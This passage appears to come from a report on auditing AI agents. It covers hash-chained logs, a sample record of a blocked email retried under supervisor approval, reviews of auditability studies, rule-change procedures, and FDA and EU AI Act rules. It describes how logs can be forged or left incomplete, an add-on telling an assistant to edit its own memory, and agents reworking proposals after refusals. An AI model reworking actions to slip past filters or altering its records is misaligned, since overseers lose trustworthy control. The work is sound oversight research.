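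The paper defines a system as auditable if it passes a threshold on each of seven measures. The system's owner sets the thresholds, and the paper gives no guidance on how high they should be. A company could therefore set them low and still truthfully describe its agent as auditable, so an auditor should ask which thresholds it used.

The framework also covers only rules that a program can check from the record, such as "get approval before using this tool." It does not cover rules like "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer." A log can preserve a classifier's output for such a rule, but someone still has to judge whether that output was correct.

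### A record of one blocked email

In a variation on the example, an insurance company's filter blocks the agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. A record of this might include the rule the filter applied, MAIL-07, which covers emails to recipients who are not on an approved list. The rule blocks any email that a classifier scores at 0.5 or more for personal information, and it holds emails that score from 0.3 up to 0.5 until a supervisor approves them.

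| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | 1041, 14:02:07 | 1042, 14:03:31 |
| Retry of | None | 1041 |
| Requested by | Clerk 12, through the claims assistant | Clerk 12, through the claims assistant |
| Proposed action | Email a garage the customer's name, home address and claim number | Email the same garage the claim number and repair date |
| Facts used | Garage not on list; score 0.91 from classifier version 5 | Garage not on list; score 0.38 from classifier version 5 |
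| Rule and version | MAIL-07, version 3 | MAIL-07, version 3 |
| Decision | Block | Hold for approval |
| Approver | Not applicable | Supervisor 4, 14:09:50 |
| Outcome | Not sent; agent received the reason | Sent at 14:09:52 |
| Hash of previous entry | 5d90… | b27c… |
| Hash of this entry | b27c… | e416… |

(In a log that allows only additions, the approval and the sending would be separate entries. The table combines them so that they are easier to read.)

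If the approver field were deleted from the whole log, the auditor would still know what the email contained, who requested it, which rule applied and when it went out. But MAIL-07 allowed this email only with a supervisor's approval, and without a record of that approval the auditor could not tell whether the email complied. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the log cannot establish whether anyone broke the rule. Adding more entries without that field would not help.

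If the rule's version were deleted, an auditor who finds that MAIL-07 now blocks everything above 0.3 could not tell whether the filter made a mistake in March or correctly applied an older rule. If entry 1041 were deleted, the second email would look like a routine message that a supervisor approved. The auditor would not know that the agent had first tried to send the customer's address, and the supervisor may not have known either.

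Many existing tools would leave gaps of this kind. Nian and colleagues report that AgentSpec, the rule language from the example about transfers to Bob, keeps an agent's history only while the agent runs. They also found a community-written add-on for an AI assistant that instructed the assistant to edit its own memory file. Such an edit can change the assistant's behaviour in every later session, so a log of emails and payments should also include changes to memory.

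### Protecting the log

Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, people can only add entries. The third uses a hash chain, and the highest adds digital signatures to it.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing the data even slightly gives a different code, and nobody has a practical way to construct other data with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

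*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = H(*h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, *r*<sub>*n*</sub>),

where *r*<sub>*n*</sub> is the content of entry *n*. If somebody changes the decision in entry 1041 from "block" to "allow", its hash is no longer b27c…, but entry 1042 still contains b27c…, so the two don't match.

A forger could hide the change by recomputing every later hash. Digital signatures prevent this if the forger does not have the signing key. But the company that owns the log often holds the key, so it could rewrite the log and sign it again. An easy precaution is to send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day. The auditor can't learn anything useful about the emails from the hash, but can use it to detect any later change to the entries it covers.

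None of this helps with an entry that the company never wrote. To find a missing entry, an auditor needs a second source, such as the mail server's own list of sent messages. Services Australia used its own logs this way when it searched them for activity that OpenAI had not reported. Signing a log late also cannot establish that nobody edited the entries before it was signed.

### How strong the evidence is

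Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies, all using tools that they developed themselves.

For the first, they used a program to scan the code of six well-known open-source agent projects for security weaknesses. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. The researchers reason that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan did not measure the quality of any log.

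The number 617 should also be treated with caution, because only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The researchers also ran a later version on a seventh project, the assistant OpenClaw, where an automatic review set aside 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

The second study tested Aegis, a filter that checks tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records. It blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. Language models typically take 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so this is good evidence that a filter can check and record calls without noticeably slowing an agent down, though the delay figures exclude time spent waiting for a person. Aegis records which agent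 made a call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

The third study covers auditing without a log. As each agent writes, the method slightly biases its word choice in a pattern tied to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a document. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly.

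The method did much worse in a harder test, after the researchers had removed every agent's identity. It scored 22 to 24 percent, while other methods scored 0 to 4 percent. The near-zero scores suggest a stricter measure than the share of correct names, since guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 percent of the time. If the test did count only correct names, 22 to 24 percent would be a poor result.

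Either way, someone has to build the pattern into the agents beforehand. The method also cannot show whether anyone approved an email, so it cannot replace a log.

The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet audited any system from start to finish. In the meantime, they propose that developers publish a short "Auditability Card" with one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. On their sample card for Aegis, the answer to the sixth question is "No built-in recovery".

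### Changing a rule

A company needs procedures for the rules themselves, because even a perfect log of MAIL-07's decisions would not record why the threshold is 0.5 or who chose it. The argument for these procedures comes mostly from failures where they were missing, since nobody seems to have compared similar companies with and without them.

Every rule should have a named owner and a written reason. After the Tempe crash, investigators' reports did not identify who had approved the one-second braking delay. For MAIL-07, the reason might be that, in a test, a threshold of 0.5 missed 8 of 50 violations and blocked 95 of 950 harmless emails. Later staff can also tell when a reason this specific is out of date. Once the company replaces version 5 of the classifier, the test results no longer apply and the owner has to repeat the test.

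Someone other than the owner should review each change. At Wilson-Davis, the head trader was responsible for the controls on traders whose profits partly determined his pay. A reviewer needs to be free of such incentives and have enough time to consider which accidents the rules would fail to stop.

Before a change takes effect, the reviewer can replay old proposals through the new version. For example, the AWS rule refuses refunds of exactly $500. If someone changes "below 500" to "500 or less", the reviewer can run last year's refund requests through both versions and list every request for which the results differ. All of them should be for exactly $500. If the list includes a request for $620, the change had an unintended effect.

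A reviewer can replay a decision correctly only with the facts as they stood at the time. If the reviewer looks up today's list of approved recipients, the garage may be on it, and the old decision will seem wrong. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to advice that language models give in chemical plants. Each piece of advice becomes a structured record, and a program checks it against a versioned profile of the plant. Anyone with the same record, profile, simulator settings and version of the checking program can repeat the checks.

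Misra and colleagues also recommend that reports list every check a proposal failed, not just the first. If two rules would each have blocked an email but the log records only one, the filter's owner may relax that rule expecting the email to go out, and the other rule will still block it. Their paper is a draft, partly from a company in this business, and it offers no evidence that replay finds more errors than other kinds of testing.

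Replay's larger weakness is that it treats the proposals as fixed. Ray's experiments showed that agents respond to a refusal by proposing something else, and old logs don't show what agents would propose under a new rule. A company should therefore release the change in stages. The new version can first run beside the old one, only recording what it would have decided. It can then control a small share of the traffic, and later all of it.

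The small share has to be large enough to reveal errors. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen emails and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 1 percent, because at a 1 percent rate there is about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding none. A short trial provides little assurance about rare and serious violations, so the reviewer should add test cases that deliberately attempt them.

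The company also needs a way to restore an earlier version of the filter. Staff should rehearse it, because Knight made its problem worse when it tried to restore old code. A successful rollback still doesn't recall emails that the agent has already sent.

Exceptions should expire automatically. FINRA found brokers that raised a limit during the day without making sure they later restored the old one. An expiry time in the exception restores the old limit without anyone having to remember.

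### Reviewing a rule in use

A log of interventions includes false blocks but not missed violations, because the filter did not act on those. A reviewer therefore has to read a random sample of the emails MAIL-07 allowed, as well as some of those it blocked.

Near misses deserve a larger share of the reviewer's time. Examples are an email that scored 0.29, a series of $499 refunds to one customer, and a successful action right after a blocked one. Each may be innocent, but violations are probably more common among near misses than among ordinary actions.

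Rules that never trigger are easy to forget. Perhaps nobody attempts the violation, or perhaps the rule is faulty, like the one in *NOMOS* that checked an argument several of its tools lacked. A reviewer can find out by submitting a harmless test call that violates the rule and seeing whether the filter blocks it.

### The FDA's plans for future changes

Reviewing every change separately can take so long that owners leave bad rules in place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same problem with medical devices that contain learned models. Manufacturers want to retrain the models regularly, but a change that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new application.

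A law Congress passed in 2022 lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency expects. The FDA (2025) has since reissued this guidance, but a plan still has the same three parts (Ballard Spahr, 2025). The last column of the table shows how a shop might apply them to its refund cap.

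| Part | For a medical device | For a refund cap |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it and how often it may happen | The cap may move between $400 and $600, at most once a quarter |
| Modification protocol | The data, tests, acceptance criteria and steps for the update | Replay 90 days of requests, then try the new cap in a tenth of shops for two weeks; adopt it only if monthly refunds rise by less than $20,000 |
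| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together | Fewer customers wait for a manager, but each fraudulent refund can cost more |

The most useful feature is that the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria before it sees the results. If a change fails the criteria and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to an unrelated cause, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not make the change. Without criteria set in advance, a team that has worked on an update for months can easily find reasons to accept a disappointing result.

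The manufacturer should also compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one. If the shop raises its cap by 5 percent five times, each step looks small, but the cap ends up 28 percent higher, at $638, and outside the plan's range. A manufacturer generally has to submit a new application to widen that range, so it cannot loosen the plan alone.

Other parts of the guidance help outsiders follow what happened. The plan has a version number, which the FDA cites in its letter of authorisation. A table links every planned change to the tests that support it. Public documents summarise the planned changes and explain how users will hear about them.

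The FDA's recommendations do not bind manufacturers, but an authorised plan has legal force. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can go to court to seize it or stop its sale.

A shop has no such agency checking its plan. It could ask an outside auditor to approve the range, but the auditor needs the right to refuse, and the shop pays the auditor. Plans also suit foreseeable changes, whereas after an attack the shop may need a stricter rule within minutes. It could let staff tighten rules immediately but loosen them only under the plan. A strict rule can also do harm, for example by delaying an urgent message from a hospital, so an emergency rule should expire unless someone reviews it.

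### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest legal duties to keep records of this kind, but they do not apply yet. They concern two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first, listed in Annex III, includes AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second, under Annex I, is AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. A shop's refund assistant would probably belong to neither group.

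The Act separates the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it.

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
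| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to competent people with real authority, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The documentation under Article 11 has to describe any changes the provider has planned, which resembles the FDA's approach. Article 14 mentions automation bias, the habit that led Colorado's caseworkers to approve wrong decisions. Articles 14 and 26 together require a system that people can stop and someone with the authority to stop it. Operators could stop Uber's test car, but the company rarely checked whether they were watching the road.

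Article 12 requires less than the insurance company's log records. Its text, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* page, requires logs of events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help providers and deployers monitor the system. For most systems, it does not list the fields a log must contain. A provider might argue that a log without rule versions or rejected proposals is enough, and regulators or technical standards would have to settle the question.

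A six-month minimum is also short. In August 2026, Anthropic found its fourth incident in transcripts from January, which a company that kept records for only six months could already have deleted.

The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. All five articles in the table are in those sections and now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The regulation also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and some slightly larger ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, which reproduces the text.

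The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but for at least another year, these articles will not ensure that a log exists when an Annex III system turns someone down for a job or a loan.

### Proving that a secret rule was applied

Companies often object that publishing their rules would help people get around them. For example, a bank that reveals its exact fraud thresholds makes fraud easier. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue that an organisation can use two cryptographic tools to keep a rule secret and still prove that it applied the same rule to everyone. They call this *procedural regularity*.

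The first is a *commitment*. Before it makes any decisions, the bank computes

*C* = H(*rule*, *k*),

where *k* is a long random number, and publishes *C*. Nobody can work out the rule from *C*. The random number matters because an outsider could otherwise guess a simple rule by hashing "block above $400", "block above $401" and so on until one matched. But the bank cannot switch to another rule later, because it could not find one that gives the same *C*.

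The second is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing why. When the bank blocks a payment, it gives the customer a proof that applying the committed rule to the facts of the payment results in a block. The customer's software can check the proof without access to the rule. If a court later orders the bank to disclose the rule and *k*, anyone can recompute *C* and confirm that this was the rule in force.

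Hand-coded filters suit this method well because it is much easier to prove things about a rule with a few comparisons than about a large neural network. The method would detect a company that secretly used a stricter rule for some customers or invented a rule after a complaint.

A cryptographic proof that a rule was applied consistently would not reveal a bad rule. Colorado could have proved that it applied its unlawful cancer rule to every patient in the same way. The proof also does not verify the input data, so a wrong decision based on false data can still have a valid proof. Someone has to see the rule and test it to find these errors. A regulator or auditor can do that in confidence, as SEC examiners do with brokers' controls. Cryptographic proofs are most useful to people who have no access to the rule and do not trust the examiner.

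### Privacy, cost and consequences

An audit log can leak the personal information it helps to protect. Entry 1041, for example, contains the address that the filter withheld from the garage. Nian and colleagues concede that detailed audit records can conflict with privacy laws that require organisations to collect as little personal data as possible, but they do not work out a solution.

A company can partly reconcile deleting emails with keeping the log's hash chain intact. It stores each email's text separately, with few readers, and in place of the text it logs a hash computed from the text and a random number. When the company deletes the text and the number, the hash chain remains intact. An auditor can still see that the filter blocked an email with a score of 0.91, but can no longer judge whether the score was right. The company should therefore keep the text at least until the deadline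 for customer complaints has passed.

Storage and computing are cheap. An entry like 1041 takes up a few kilobytes, so a million would fill a few gigabytes. People's time costs far more, because somebody has to read the samples, write the reasons and rehearse the rollbacks. To limit that time, a company can reasonably review a rule about patients' records every month and a rule about meeting rooms once a year. Poor records can also be expensive. OpenAI put the cost of searching its old files at more than $500,000 a day.

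The hardest objection to answer is that a company can pay for all these measures and then ignore the results, much as Knight's staff left their warning emails unread.

A company can make some consequences automatic. For example, the claims assistant's permission to email people outside the company could lapse at the end of each quarter unless the reviewer has signed off on MAIL-07. A late review would then stop the emails, which would give the managers who depend on them a reason to get the review done. But the same managers might be able to remove the expiry date. Only somebody they cannot overrule, such as a regulator, a court or a customer with a contract, can hold them accountable for doing so.
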